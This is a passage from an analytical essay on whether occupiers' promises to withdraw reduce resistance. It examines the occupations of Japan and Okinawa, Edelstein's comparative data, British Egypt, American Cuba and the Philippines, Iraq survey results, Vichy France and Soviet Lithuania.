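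The worst political riot of the period took place in Tokyo on 1 May 1952, three days after Japan regained its sovereignty. Demonstrators fought the police outside the palace and burned American cars, and two people died. Many were angry that American troops were staying under the security treaty. Far larger crowds protested against that treaty in 1960. People demonstrated against American soldiers more once the Japanese had their own government, because it was less dangerous and more likely to have an effect.

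This episode is weaker evidence against the promise's influence than it appears. The Americans retreated from reform, but they never withdrew their promise to leave, and MacArthur was calling for a peace treaty only weeks after he banned the strike. Disappointed socialists could still expect a sovereign Japan in a few years. Their restraint therefore shows that people will put up with an occupier that breaks its word about how it will govern, but not what the socialists would have done if the Americans had announced that they were staying in charge.

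### Okinawa, held without a date

American forces captured Okinawa in June 1945 after a battle that killed perhaps a quarter of the island's civilians. When the rest of Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, the peace treaty left the United States with full power to govern Okinawa and the other Ryukyu Islands. In January 1954 President Dwight Eisenhower told Congress that the United States would keep its bases there "indefinitely".

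Okinawa had the same occupier as the mainland, and its people had also been Japanese subjects who had heard the same emperor. But the Americans wanted Okinawa's land, which they were covering with airfields, and for more than twenty years they gave no date for returning it. If a believable promise to leave is what prevents resistance, Okinawa should have been much more violent than the mainland.

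In 1951, while diplomats were preparing the peace treaty, about 70 per cent of Okinawa's voters signed petitions to return to Japan. But the first large confrontation was over farmland. In 1955 American soldiers used bulldozers to clear farmers from their fields at Isahama and on the small island of Ie. A committee of the US Congress then endorsed a plan to pay landowners a single lump sum, which the landowners took to mean that they would never get the land back. In the summer of 1956 well over 100,000 people joined rallies, out of a population of about 800,000. The Americans responded by putting some towns off limits to soldiers, which hurt the shops and bars that depended on them. But by 1959 they had dropped the lump sums and were paying much higher rents.

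The Americans were less tolerant of political opponents. In December 1956 voters in Naha, Okinawa's capital, elected Kamejiro Senaga mayor, although the Americans regarded him as a communist and had jailed him. Within a year they changed the election rules and removed him.

In 1960 teachers, trade unions and opposition parties formed a council to campaign for Okinawa's return to Japan. The American war in Vietnam made the campaign more urgent, since bombers flew from Okinawa and one crashed at Kadena air base in November 1968. That same month Okinawans directly elected their chief executive for the first time and chose Chobyo Yara, a teachers' leader who wanted immediate return. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon and the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, agreed that the United States would hand the islands back in 1972.

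The most violent protest came after Okinawans had learned the year in which American rule would end. On the night of 20 December 1970 an American driver hit an Okinawan man in Koza, a town beside Kadena Air Base. Days earlier a military court had acquitted an American serviceman who had killed a woman with his car. A crowd of several thousand gathered, overturned and burned more than 70 American vehicles, and broke into the base. Dozens of people were hurt, but nobody died. The promise had not calmed the crowd's anger at courts that excused Americans.

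Okinawans had several reasons to keep their protests mostly peaceful:

- The island is small and held tens of thousands of American troops. Guerrillas would have had nowhere to hide and nobody to supply them.
- Many families had lost relatives in the battle and had no wish to see another war.
- Tens of thousands of people worked on the bases or sold things to those who did.
- Peaceful protest got results. It raised the rents, and it embarrassed the Japanese government, whose goodwill the Americans needed if they were to keep their bases on the mainland.

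Some of the leaders also chose non-violence. The farmers of Ie drew up rules for dealing with American officers, including one against raising a hand above the ear while talking, in case it looked like a threat.

Okinawans also had some grounds for hope. At the San Francisco conference John Foster Dulles, who had negotiated the peace treaty for the United States, said that Japan kept "residual sovereignty" over the islands, which implied that they might one day return to Japan. In December 1953 the Americans returned the northernmost group, the Amami Islands. Okinawans therefore had a vague promise with no date rather than a flat refusal, so their case is imperfect evidence about populations with no hope at all.

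Okinawa is still hard to reconcile with the view that people will put up with foreign rule only if they have a believable date for its end. The Americans governed Okinawa for 27 years, took its best farmland and removed an elected mayor, yet never faced an insurgency. Governing the islands did, however, cause them steadily more political harm. By the late 1960s American officials feared that if they kept governing the islands, they might lose the use of the bases and damage the alliance with Japan. They gave up the government and kept the bases. Unarmed protest therefore met the standard set at the start, that resistance matters when it makes a ruler lose more than it gains, but it worked because the United States cared what Japan thought of it.

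### How much the promise explains

In Germany, the promise of restored self-rule came too late to cause the quiet of 1945. In Japan, the published terms may have made surrender easier for some ministers, but most ordinary people submitted because the emperor told them to and they were worn out. Many were still afraid of the Americans when they submitted. In both countries, fighting on looked hopeless, and people could see that the victors were feeding them and not killing them, which removed the most desperate motive to resist.

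The promise more plausibly helped secure the cooperation that followed. An occupier needs local people to stand for mayor, run ministries and draft laws. Unlike others, they risk being remembered as collaborators if foreign rule continues, so they have good reason to care whether the occupier is leaving. The German community leaders who remembered the Stuttgart speech so well were people of this kind, and more than a quarter of them worked for German public authorities. Over the previous year, 37 per cent of them had become friendlier towards the United States and 17 per cent less friendly. In Japan, Yoshida's government offered bases in the hope of an earlier treaty, which made sense only if it thought the Americans would grant one in return. This does not prove that such people would have refused to serve an occupier who promised nothing, and many officials in both countries would have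 needed the salary.

The second premise, that Germans and Japanese believed the promise, is therefore only partly true. Most probably assumed foreign rule would eventually end, but few Germans expected it to end soon, and many people in both countries had barely heard what the Allies had offered. The third premise, that this belief reduced resistance, is false or nearly so for the first year.

Belief in the promises could still have caused compliance in later years. By 1950 West Germans and Japanese had recovered some of their strength, and they might have begun to resist if they had become convinced that the Americans would never return their sovereignty. Because the Americans gave them no reason to think this, neither country's history can show whether they would have.

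## How promises to leave fared in other occupations

Germany and Japan in 1945 were a poor test of whether a promise to leave prevents resistance, because neither population had much hope of winning if it fought. Other occupied peoples were less thoroughly defeated, and many had better reasons to doubt the occupier. Edelstein's *Occupational Hazards* compares 24 occupations, and at first sight its results suggest that such promises help.

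### Twenty-four occupations since 1815

Edelstein looked for occupations after each war since 1815 in the Correlates of War data, a standard list in political science, and added some that had not followed a war. He left out occupations that served only as security for a debt, such as the German occupation of six French departments after the war of 1870–71. This omission is unfortunate because a sum of money is about as clear a condition for leaving as an occupier can set. The Germans left in 1873, soon after France finished paying.

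He rated the credibility of each occupier's guarantee to withdraw and let an independent local government take over. He also rated each case on his other two conditions, a need for outside help and a shared external enemy. He counted an occupation as a success if it secured the occupier's interests for the long term and the benefits outweighed the burden. By this standard, seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed.

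The table sorts the cases by his ratings. Each cell gives successes, mixed results and failures, in that order.

| Credibility of the promise | All 24 | Shared external threat (7) | No shared external threat (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Medium | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Low | 0, 2, 10 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 10 |

Of the 24 occupations, four of the six in which the occupier's promise to leave was highly credible succeeded, and none of the twelve in which its credibility was low did. But six of the seven successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, when occupier and occupied shared an enemy. None of the occupations with a shared threat failed outright, including the American one in southern Korea, where he rates the promise's credibility as low.

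Among the fourteen occupations without a shared threat, two of the three occupiers with highly credible promises avoided outright failure, compared with one of the eleven whose promises had low credibility. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to credible promises about one time in eleven. The pattern therefore remains, but it is weak and depends on single cases. One is the Saar, a German coalfield that France occupied under the League of Nations after the First World War. Edelstein calls the result mixed because France got its coal but the inhabitants voted in 1935 to rejoin a hostile Germany. If he had called it a failure, chance alone would produce a split at least as favourable as the resulting split about two times in five.

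The need for outside help explains more. The next table sorts the same 17 cases by whether the population thought it needed the occupier.

| Population saw a need for help | High credibility | Medium credibility | Low credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | France 1815: success; Rhineland: failure | None | Eastern Austria: failure |
| Partly | Saar: mixed | Palestine: mixed | Ili, in western China: mixed |
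| No | None | Istanbul and British-ruled Iraq: failures | Nine cases, all failures |

Within each row, the credibility of the promise makes hardly any difference to the outcome. The eleven occupations that local people considered unnecessary all failed, and the three they considered partly necessary all had mixed results. This comparison may understate the effect of the promise, since people who trust an occupier to leave may find it easier to admit that they need its help. Edelstein says that need, threat and credibility are effects of a successful occupation as well as causes of it. Even so, these 24 cases cannot show that credible promises have an effect of their own.

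### What the ratings measure

Edelstein's credibility ratings do not measure what people believed. Edelstein rates the Western powers' promise to West Germany high and the American promise to Japan only medium, even though Japan had an explicit promise before it surrendered. The Germans had none for sixteen months, and few of them expected a short occupation.

He rates West Germany higher because its occupiers had partners. All six occupations with high ratings involved several powers or supervision by an international body, and no power acting alone got more than a medium rating. Partners also bring troops and money and restrain one another, so a shared occupation might go better even if people in the occupied country gave no thought to when it would end.

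Another difficulty is that Edelstein knew how each case had turned out when he rated it, and a promise the occupier kept is bound to look more credible than one it broke. He gives the American occupation of Cuba from 1898 a low rating, although Congress had promised by law to leave and the troops went home within four years. His reason is that the Americans kept the right to come back, but the Cubans could not have known in 1898 that they would.

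He also measures an outcome other than resistance. He counts Okinawa as a success and the Rhineland as a failure, although according to the American army's own history, most of the hatred in the Rhineland was on the side of the conquerors. The Soviet occupation of eastern Austria failed because Austrians voted against communism, not because they took up arms.

The evidence for promises looks stronger when the cases are sorted by armed revolt. None of the six occupations with highly credible promises faced a sustained revolt, while at least eight of the twelve with low credibility did at some point: those in Egypt, the Philippines, Haiti, the Dominican Republic, southern Korea, Cambodia, southern Lebanon and the Palestinian territories. But a revolt can also lower a promise's credibility, because an occupier under attack finds reasons to stay, and a historian then rates its promise low. In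 the Philippines the fighting started before the Americans had settled how they would govern. In Iraq the promise itself helped to start the revolt. Britain was to hold the country under a League of Nations mandate to prepare it for independence. Tribes and townspeople took the mandate for colonial rule under another name and rebelled in 1920, within months of learning of it.

The occupation of France after Napoleon's final defeat was the one success without a shared enemy. Under a treaty of November 1815, Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept 150,000 troops in the north and east of the country, at French expense, for at most five years. They could leave after three if France behaved and kept up its payments. They withdrew 30,000 men in 1817 and the rest in 1818. The promise was close to ideal because France had a deadline, could check the conditions, and saw a partial withdrawal first.

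Marcum (2015), in *To Dictate the Peace*, a dissertation on why some victors lose the occupation, reads the French case differently. He agrees that no outside threat explains it, and adds that the occupying army refrained from coercion. He attributes the outcome to the French king and his ministers, whom the Allies pressed for three years to carry out terms that were burdensome to them. He argues that an occupier succeeds by leaving a country's leaders only the choice to comply or refuse. This also fits Japan, where a few men decided to surrender and most people obeyed. If Marcum is right, studies of what the whole population believed often examine the wrong people.

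The choice of cases also affects the result. Marcum counts 137 occupations arising from wars between states from 1815 to 2003. Columbia University's page on Simon Collard-Wexler, who did research there on violent resistance to occupation, mentions more than 160 since the early 1900s. In the 2008 book that grew out of his article, Edelstein raised his total to 26 past cases and still counted only seven successes. With numbers this small, the histories of particular occupations are more informative than the totals.

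### Egypt, where Britain kept promising to go

Britain reluctantly occupied Egypt in 1882 after a nationalist movement in the army had alarmed European bondholders and the British government, which wanted safe passage through the Suez Canal. Edward Malet, the British consul general in Cairo, disliked the idea of going to war for bondholders against the first attempt at parliamentary government in a Muslim country. The prime minister, William Gladstone, said that an indefinite occupation would violate all his government's principles and "the pledge they have given to Europe".

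By 1907 Britain had declared nearly 120 times that it would leave Egypt, about once every eleven weeks of the occupation. The British probably meant it, at least at first. Evelyn Baring, who ran the country, wrote in 1890 that many officials had arrived "with evacuation on the brain" and that all those he had known were cured of it. They feared that if Britain left, Egypt would collapse, choose an unfriendly government or fall to another European power.

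Gladstone had made his pledge to Europe, and for twenty years only the European powers could hold Britain to it. In 1887 British negotiators agreed with the Ottoman sultan, Egypt's nominal overlord, to withdraw within three years. But Britain insisted on a right to return, and France and Russia, which objected to this, pressed the sultan into refusing to ratify the agreement. In 1904 France promised to stop asking for a withdrawal date in return for a free hand in Morocco. This left almost no penalty for breaking the promise (R in the earlier notation), and Britain no longer had any reason to leave.

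Egypt was not in revolt by the 1890s, even though nobody believed Britain's promise to leave, so disbelief in such a promise does not always lead to revolt. Britain began with 30,000 troops and soon needed fewer than 10,000, in a country that had about 11 million people by 1907. It had destroyed the Egyptian army in 1882, but a generation then grew up under the occupation without a rising. Taxes on peasants fell and irrigation improved. The historian Afaf Lutfi al-Sayyid judges that Egyptians respected Baring for his reforms but feared and disliked him for taking power that should have been theirs.

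Britain declared Egypt a protectorate at the start of the First World War, replacing its promise to leave with an open claim to stay. During the war, the army took labourers, animals and crops. A rising began in 1919 when the British arrested Saad Zaghlul, a politician who wanted to put the case for independence to the Paris peace conference. Strikes and riots spread across the country, crowds tore up railway lines, and soldiers killed at least 800 Egyptians. In 1922 Britain recognised Egypt as independent but kept control of its defence and of the route to India. Edelstein dates the end of the occupation to 1954, when Britain agreed to leave its base on the Suez Canal. The last troops left in June 1956.

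The rising fits the idea that people will fight once they lose hope of a foreign power leaving, but the 37 quiet years before it do not. The historian Niall Ferguson considers the occupation a success for the British and recommends their method of assuring people that they were leaving while repeatedly putting it off, which he calls "willful hypocrisy". Edelstein objects that Britain might have kept the use of the canal without any occupation, and that this one cost far more than anyone had intended. His objection is about whether the occupation was worthwhile, and doesn't address Ferguson's point that an occupier can break its promise for decades without serious consequences.

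### Cuba and the Philippines in 1898

In 1898 the United States went to war with Spain and took over two Spanish colonies, Cuba and the Philippines, where rebel armies had already been fighting for independence. Congress had promised the Cubans independence in advance but had made no promise to the Filipinos. Edelstein rates the promise low in both cases and both occupations as failures, so his table doesn't show this difference, although it is the most useful comparison among his cases.

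Congress made the promise to Cuba in the Teller amendment, adopted in April 1898, before the United States began fighting Spain. The United States said it did not intend to rule the island except to pacify it, and promised that it would then "leave the government and control of the island to its people". Because the promise was law, it was harder for a later president to abandon than a speech. It was also more believable because some of its supporters had a selfish motive for keeping Cuba separate, as American sugar growers did not want Cuban sugar to enter the country tariff-free.

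Cubans did not fight the Americans. In 1899 more than 30,000 soldiers of the rebel army gave up their rifles in exchange for 75 dollars each from the United States. Their general, Máximo Gómez, supported the payment, and when the rebels' assembly dismissed him for it, the public took his side. The earlier model predicts this outcome for a population that can fight and believes the promise.

In the Philippines, the rebel leader Emilio Aguinaldo had declared independence in June 1898, and his army held most of the main island, Luzon, outside Manila. In December Spain sold the archipelago to the United States for 20 million dollars, and President William McKinley claimed sovereignty over it. Fighting broke out on 4 February 1899. Ten days later the Senate voted on a resolution to promise the Filipinos independence, much as the Teller amendment had promised it to the Cubans. The senators tied,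 and the vice president broke the tie by voting against the resolution. By the time the United States declared the war over in 1902, more than 4,200 Americans and about 20,000 Filipino fighters had died, along with perhaps 200,000 civilians, most of them from hunger and disease.

The United States occupied both Cuba and the Philippines in the same year, and each had an army fresh from rebellion, but only Cuba had a legal promise that the Americans would leave, and it stayed quiet. No other pair of cases in this history supports the promise's effect as strongly. But the colonies also differed in other ways. Cubans were more exhausted, because Spain had forced rural people into guarded towns, where well over 100,000 died. Aguinaldo had a government and territory to defend, while the Cuban rebels' civil government had little authority. The Americans had also explicitly claimed the Philippines,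 which was more provoking than saying nothing. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the promise to Cuba and how much from the open announcement that the Americans meant to stay in the Philippines.

The United States then partly kept its promise to Cuba. In 1901 Congress made withdrawal conditional on the Platt amendment, which gave the United States the right to intervene in Cuba to keep order and required Cuba to provide land for naval bases. The Cuban constitutional convention accepted it in June 1901, by sixteen votes to eleven, because the alternative was indefinite occupation. The troops left in May 1902. The military governor, General Leonard Wood, announced that he had built a republic modelled on the United States, though he had written privately that the Platt amendment left Cuba little or no independence.

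The Cubans got self-rule and withdrawal on time but not full sovereignty, and their army had disbanded before they learned of the difference. This is the danger of disarming first, as calculated earlier. The Platt amendment also unintentionally encouraged rebellion. After the governing party swept the 1905 elections, the opposition could expect that enough disorder would bring the Americans back. It rebelled the next year, and the Americans returned. They stayed until 1909 and sent troops again in 1912 and 1917.

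### Two promises of independence to the Philippines

Once the United States had beaten Aguinaldo, it began to lose interest in the Philippines. By 1907 President Theodore Roosevelt was calling the islands "our heel of Achilles" because they would be so hard to defend against Japan. A 1916 law promised independence once the Philippines had a stable government, but set no date. In 1934 Congress provided for ten years of self-rule under American sovereignty and then full independence, which put the date at 4 July 1946.

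Filipinos had good reason to believe the American promise to leave by a set date. American farmers wanted to tax Philippine sugar and coconut oil as foreign goods, and American unions wanted to keep out Filipino workers, so many voters were pressing Congress to leave. Filipinos elected their own president in 1935, but the promise did not satisfy everyone. In May of that year, several thousand peasants from a movement that wanted independence at once seized town halls near Manila, and about sixty people died.

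Japan invaded the Philippines in December 1941. In January 1942 its prime minister, Hideki Tojo, promised the country independence if its people cooperated. In October 1943 Japan recognised a nominally independent Philippine republic under José Laurel, nearly three years before the date the United States had promised for independence. On the same day, the republic signed an alliance that let the Japanese army operate freely throughout the country.

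Most Filipinos who took a side preferred the American promise. Filipinos had made up most of the army that held the Bataan peninsula against the Japanese in early 1942. Guerrilla bands formed on almost every large island, and the resistance grew after Japan granted independence. The US Army later recognised about 260,000 people as guerrillas, in a population of about 17 million. Japan's offer failed in the way the idea of costly signals predicts, because a conqueror gives up very little by proclaiming a republic if its army stays. Filipinos had been electing their own officials since before the war and could tell such a republic from self-rule.

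Filipino guerrillas had many other reasons to fight. Japanese troops had killed thousands of prisoners on the march from Bataan. They tortured suspects, and they took rice while people went hungry. American submarines brought the guerrillas weapons and radios, and General MacArthur had promised to return with an army, which raised r, the chance that resistance would win. One of the strongest guerrilla forces, the communist-led Hukbalahap, wanted land reform. It fought the landlords as well as the Japanese, and within months of independence it was at war with the Philippine government. Laurel and many other politicians worked with Japan, and some said they did so to protect the population.

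The United States granted independence on the promised day. In the following months it obtained equal rights for American businesses in the Philippines and a 99-year lease on military bases. Manuel Roxas, the president who agreed to these terms, had held office under Laurel.

### Belief and approval of attacks in Iraq

Unlike in most of these cases, pollsters in Iraq asked the population what it expected, and they did so during an insurgency. The United States and its allies had invaded in 2003 and formally returned sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004, but about 150,000 foreign troops stayed. *What the Iraqi Public Wants* (Kull, Ramsay and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 1,150 people in all 18 governorates in the first week of January 2006. The organisation that ran the survey repeated it with another 1,150 people in September and published the results in *Most Iraqis Want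 U.S. Troops Out Within a Year* (2006). According to a Brookings briefing transcript (2012), interviewers for the September survey visited people in their homes, and the margin of error was three percentage points.

The pollsters asked people whether they thought the United States planned to have permanent bases in Iraq or to remove its forces once the country was stable, and whether they approved of attacks on the American-led forces. The table gives the percentages who expected permanent bases and who approved of attacks.

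| | Permanent bases, January | Permanent bases, September | Approve of attacks, January | Approve of attacks, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Iraqis | 80 | 77 | 47 | 61 |
| Shias | 79 | 73 | 41 | 62 |
| Sunni Arabs | 92 | 97 | 88 | 92 |
| Kurds | 67 | 58 | 16 | 15 |

About three-quarters also thought the Americans would refuse to go if the Iraqi government asked. Their suspicion was understandable. The US government said it would leave as soon as it could, but its army was building bases that it described as "enduring", and *U.S. Public Opposes Permanent Military Bases in Iraq* (2006) found that a modest majority of Americans expected permanent bases too.

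In September, 68 per cent of those who expected permanent bases approved of attacks, against 34 per cent of those who expected the Americans to leave. Kull and colleagues had noticed in January that 41 per cent of the people who approved of attacks did not want the troops out within six months. They suggested that these people saw the attacks as a way to make the Americans leave eventually. If so, a believable promise to leave should have reduced support for violence. In the September survey, more than half of the 61 per cent who approved of attacks (36 per cent of the whole sample) said they would feel less supportive if the United States committed itself to a timetable, and 23 per cent of the sample said it would make no difference.

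This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that belief about withdrawal affects attitudes to violence, but the gap between 68 and 34 per cent exaggerates the effect. Kurds were the least likely to expect permanent bases and by far the least likely to approve of attacks, while Sunni Arabs were the most likely to do both. A weighted sample that was 57 per cent Shia, 25 per cent Sunni Arab and 18 per cent Kurdish would roughly reproduce the overall figures. With that mix, about 65 per cent of those who expected permanent bases would approve of attacks, against 48 per cent of the rest, even if belief made no difference within any group. Differences between the communities could therefore account for about half of the gap.

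The change over the year is also hard to explain by beliefs about whether the Americans would leave. Among Shias, approval of attacks rose by 21 points, while the share expecting permanent bases fell by 6. The share who thought the Americans would refuse a request to leave rose by 9 points, but even if that belief had the full effect that the 34-point gap suggests, the rise would add only about 3 points to approval. During those months, Sunni bombers destroyed one of the holiest Shia shrines, at Samarra, and a sectarian war began that the Americans were failing to stop.

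Most Kurds expected the Americans to stay for good and still opposed the attacks. Like the West Berliners, they mostly wanted foreign troops there. But when pollsters asked people who wanted the troops out within six months for their main reason, most of the Sunni Arabs among them chose the answer that having foreign forces in their country offended them. Hardly anyone gave the troops' treatment of civilians as the main reason. An occupier cannot remove an objection to its presence by behaving better, though it might shorten the offence by leaving sooner.

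Approving of an attack is also very different from carrying one out. In the month of the second survey, when 97 per cent of Sunni Arabs expected permanent American bases, Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province allied with the Americans against al-Qaeda, the jihadist group that had been killing their relatives and taking over their smuggling routes. Over the next two years the United States paid about 100,000 men, most of them Sunnis and many of them former insurgents, to serve as local guards. Violence fell steeply from the middle of 2007, after the Americans had also sent more troops. The United States did not agree to a date for leaving until November 2008.

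## Holding a population without promising to leave

Almost every occupier described so far claimed, at least in public, that it would eventually leave. The fourth premise is that people who have no hope of the occupier leaving resist enough to matter. Conquerors who openly meant to stay are the best test of this premise, but Edelstein left most of them out of his comparison.

Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine from France in 1871 and kept them for 47 years. People who wanted to remain French had until October 1872 to move to France, and more than 100,000 left. Those who stayed elected deputies who protested the annexation in the German parliament, but did not take up arms. By the 1890s the protest vote had shrunk, and in the First World War about 380,000 men from the region served in the German army. Most Alsatians spoke a German dialect, which must have made German rule easier to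 bear.

France declared northern Algeria part of France in 1848, and about a million European settlers lived there by 1954, when Algerian nationalists began a war for independence. France sent more than 400,000 troops and had broken up most of the guerrilla units by 1960, but it gave Algeria independence in 1962. Neither Algeria's conqueror nor Alsace's had offered to leave, so the lack of a promise cannot explain why Algerians fought and Alsatians did not.

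### What a conqueror can extract

The political scientist Peter Liberman argues in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. His cases are the German occupations of the two world wars, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, Japan's empire in East Asia and the Soviet Union's dealings with Eastern Europe.

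Liberman thinks modern societies are especially vulnerable to coercion, even though their economies depend on skilled people doing their jobs properly. A farmer can feed himself and perhaps a few men in hiding, but a factory worker lives on wages and rations that others hand out, and both his employer and the police know his address.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, which summarizes research by the economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White, puts occupied France's payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 at 479 billion francs, with billions more in loot. In 1943 the payments equalled 55.5 per cent of French output. Germany administered the country with fewer than 40,000 unfit or over-age occupation officers, about one for every thousand inhabitants.

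That ratio understates what it took to hold France. Hundreds of thousands of German combat troops were also there, waiting for an Allied invasion, and French police did much of the occupier's work. The French also had some hope that the occupation would end. The armistice of 1940 was officially temporary, pending a peace treaty, and many people at first expected the war to end within months.

Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you*, a review of Liberman's book, calls his answer firm "but heavily qualified". He claims only that invaders can use captured economies for their own purposes, either by mobilising them intensively for a short time or by "farming" them for longer. No conqueror can take half of a country's output for long, because machines wear out and people go hungry. A conqueror that means to stay therefore has a reason to take less. The economist Mancur Olson compared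 such a ruler to a bandit who settles in one place and gains more by taxing his victims than by taking everything they have. An intention to stay may therefore make a ruler milder and give people less reason to resist.

### How the control works

People rarely rebel without some assurance that others will join them, which they usually get through parties, unions, churches, clubs or old army units. A conqueror can prevent much resistance by breaking up these groups first. *The Partisan Movement in Postwar Lithuania* (Vardys, 1969) describes captured Soviet police documents on the people whom the Soviet Union planned to remove after it annexed Lithuania in 1940. They included members of all non-communist parties, leaders of religious and youth organisations, former officers and policemen, and priests. The police did not need proof that these people had done anything, because their positions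 enabled them to organise others.

An occupier can use informers against groups that survive or form in secret. Reklaitis (2007), in *Cold War Lithuania*, quotes a trainee from a Soviet security school whom the American army questioned in Germany in 1948. His teachers had told him to recruit as many informers as possible in every branch of public life, promise them rewards, and have each one sign a paper and take a cover name. The police then watched each new informer until his work was satisfactory. Informers also do harm beyond the arrests they cause, because people who know informers are around hesitate to confide in anybody.

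Reprisals punish other people for what a resister does. They raise k, the cost of resistance in the earlier inequality, and give the resister's neighbours a reason to stop him. Reinhard Heydrich, who took over the German administration of the Czech lands in September 1941, combined reprisals with rewards. His courts sentenced about 400 people to death in two months, and he raised the fat ration for armaments workers. In private he told his officials that the territory must one day be German. After parachutists sent from Britain killed him in 1942, the Germans shot the men of the village of Lidice and executed more than a thousand other Czechs. Czech factories kept producing arms for Germany, and the Czechs did not attempt a large rising until May 1945, days before Germany surrendered.

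Reprisals can also backfire. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues that violence deters people only if they believe obedience will keep them safe, so indiscriminate killing removes the advantage of obeying. But Jason Lyall's study of Russia's war in Chechnya found that villages the Russians shelled more or less at random later had fewer insurgent attacks than similar villages they did not shell.

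Some collaborators get a promotion, extra food or a confiscated shop, and then have something to lose if the conqueror leaves. Most local officials need less persuading. A town clerk who continues to issue ration cards keeps his salary, and he can tell himself truthfully that people would go hungry if he resigned. His staying also means the conqueror doesn't have to find someone else who speaks the language and knows where the files are.

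### The French demarcation line

If local officials keep a population quiet, resistance should be lower where a conqueror leaves those officials more power. The armistice of 1940 seemed to test this. A demarcation line divided France. The German army controlled the north and the Atlantic coast, and until November 1942 a French government at Vichy governed an unoccupied south. In theory, Vichy's authority also extended to the north, but according to the City of Paris' *Vichy in Paris*, the Germans held the real power there over the police, the courts and the economy.

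Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated the line as a natural experiment. They reasoned that its exact path was arbitrary, so communes (municipalities) a few kilometres apart on opposite sides should have been alike except for who governed them. They compared resistance on the two sides using regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a jump at a boundary, and concluded that leaving authority with French officials significantly reduced resistance. They argue that this was because groups with a share of power had less reason to fight, while regions where the excluded groups were strong saw more violence.

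Communes within 20 kilometres of the demarcation line had an average of 0.80 recorded acts of sabotage on the German side and 0.41 on the Vichy side. Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, argue that the difference came from railways. Saboteurs attacked double-track lines because German troops used them, and communes on the German side were on average only 3.6 kilometres from the nearest one, against 11.7 kilometres on the Vichy side. The difference in distance was partly deliberate, because the Germans had drawn the demarcation line to keep strategic railways in their own zone (Monteiro and Kocher, *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*).

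The table gives the average number of acts of sabotage per commune within 20 kilometres of the line. The counts come from Ferwerda and Miller, and the map of the railways from Kocher and Monteiro.

| | German side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| Communes with a double-track railway | 2.57 | 2.76 |
| Communes without one | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All communes | 0.80 | 0.41 |

The German side had twice as much sabotage overall because 28 per cent of its communes had a double-track railway, compared with 10 per cent on the Vichy side. Among communes with such a railway, and among those without one, sabotage was slightly more common on the Vichy side, though the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

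The evidence is less clear closer to the line. Within 5 kilometres, the averages were about 1.5 on the German side and 0.5 on the Vichy side, and the railways account for only about half of the gap. But this comparison covers 103 communes, and the rest of the gap could be due to chance. Ferwerda and Miller had to leave out communes that the line cut through, because they could not tell on which side an attack had happened. By Kocher and Monteiro's count, that removes 89 per cent of the communes within 2.5 kilometres of the line, where a natural experiment of this kind should be strongest.

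Railway sabotage is also an odd measure of how people felt about their rulers. Armed attacks on Germans and their collaborators are a better one. Kocher and Monteiro made eight comparisons of these attacks, controlling for railways. Only two found attacks to be more common on the German side, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

Kocher and Monteiro have the stronger argument. French officials served the Germans on both sides of the demarcation line, with different amounts of independence, so comparing the two sides cannot show what would have happened without them, or whether they reduced resistance.

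The two pairs of researchers agree more about who resisted. Monteiro and Kocher's preliminary results for all of France link local violence to the strength of political extremists on the left and right, which is consistent with Ferwerda and Miller's point about excluded groups. In *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro argue that competition among French political groups and the state of the war kept nationalism from turning into general resistance. For example, a French patriot who hated the left could see collaboration as serving his country.

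### Foreign rule that people accept

The methods described so far produce compliance. In *Legitimating Alien Rule* (2015), a talk on the subject of his book *Alien Rule*, the sociologist Michael Hechter argues that foreigners can also become legitimate rulers if they govern effectively and fairly. He considers a government effective if it gives people a growing economy and plenty of public services that suit their culture, and fair if it follows proper procedures.

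One of his examples is the Republic of Genoa. Its feuding families hired an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern them because none trusted the others with the job. But a podestà normally served for a year and then had to leave, so the Genoese had the assurance that the subjects of a permanent conqueror lack.

Taiwan and Korea are better evidence because Japan meant to keep both when it annexed them, Taiwan in 1895 and Korea in 1910. In the spring of 1919 perhaps a million Koreans demonstrated for independence, and Japanese forces killed about 550 of them by the Japanese count and 7,500 by a Korean one. Taiwan had no resistance on that scale after its early guerrilla war. Hechter, Ioana Emy Matesan and Chris Hale compared the two colonies in 2009 and concluded that resistance was weaker where Japan governed more fairly and gave the local elite better opportunities. Korea had also been a kingdom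 for centuries, while Taiwan had been on the edge of the Chinese empire, and this may explain as much of the difference in resistance as Japan's policies do. After 1919 Japan allowed Korean newspapers and replaced its military police with civilian ones, and it kept Korea until it lost the Second World War.

Hechter's theory is less able to explain people who object to foreign rule itself, as many Sunni Arabs did in Iraq, one of his own cases.

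### Hope of withdrawal and hope of rescue

The Soviet Union retook Lithuania from Germany in 1944 and had no intention of leaving. By the spring of 1945, about 30,000 of the country's roughly two and a half million people were fighting the Soviets, and according to the National WWII Museum another 20,000 joined later. The fighters dominated much of the countryside for several years.

The Lithuanian partisans fought because most of them thought Soviet rule would be short. Vardys writes that most Lithuanians in 1944 expected the Western Allies and a Germany without Hitler to drive the Soviet army back. After Germany surrendered, they expected an American or British invasion. President Truman's 1947 speech announcing aid to Greece and Turkey gave the partisans hope of liberation. According to The Magazine for Corps Diplomatique's *The Unknown War*, many could recite the Atlantic Charter, the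 Anglo-American statement of 1941 in favour of self-government, but knew nothing of what the Allies had settled at Yalta and Potsdam.

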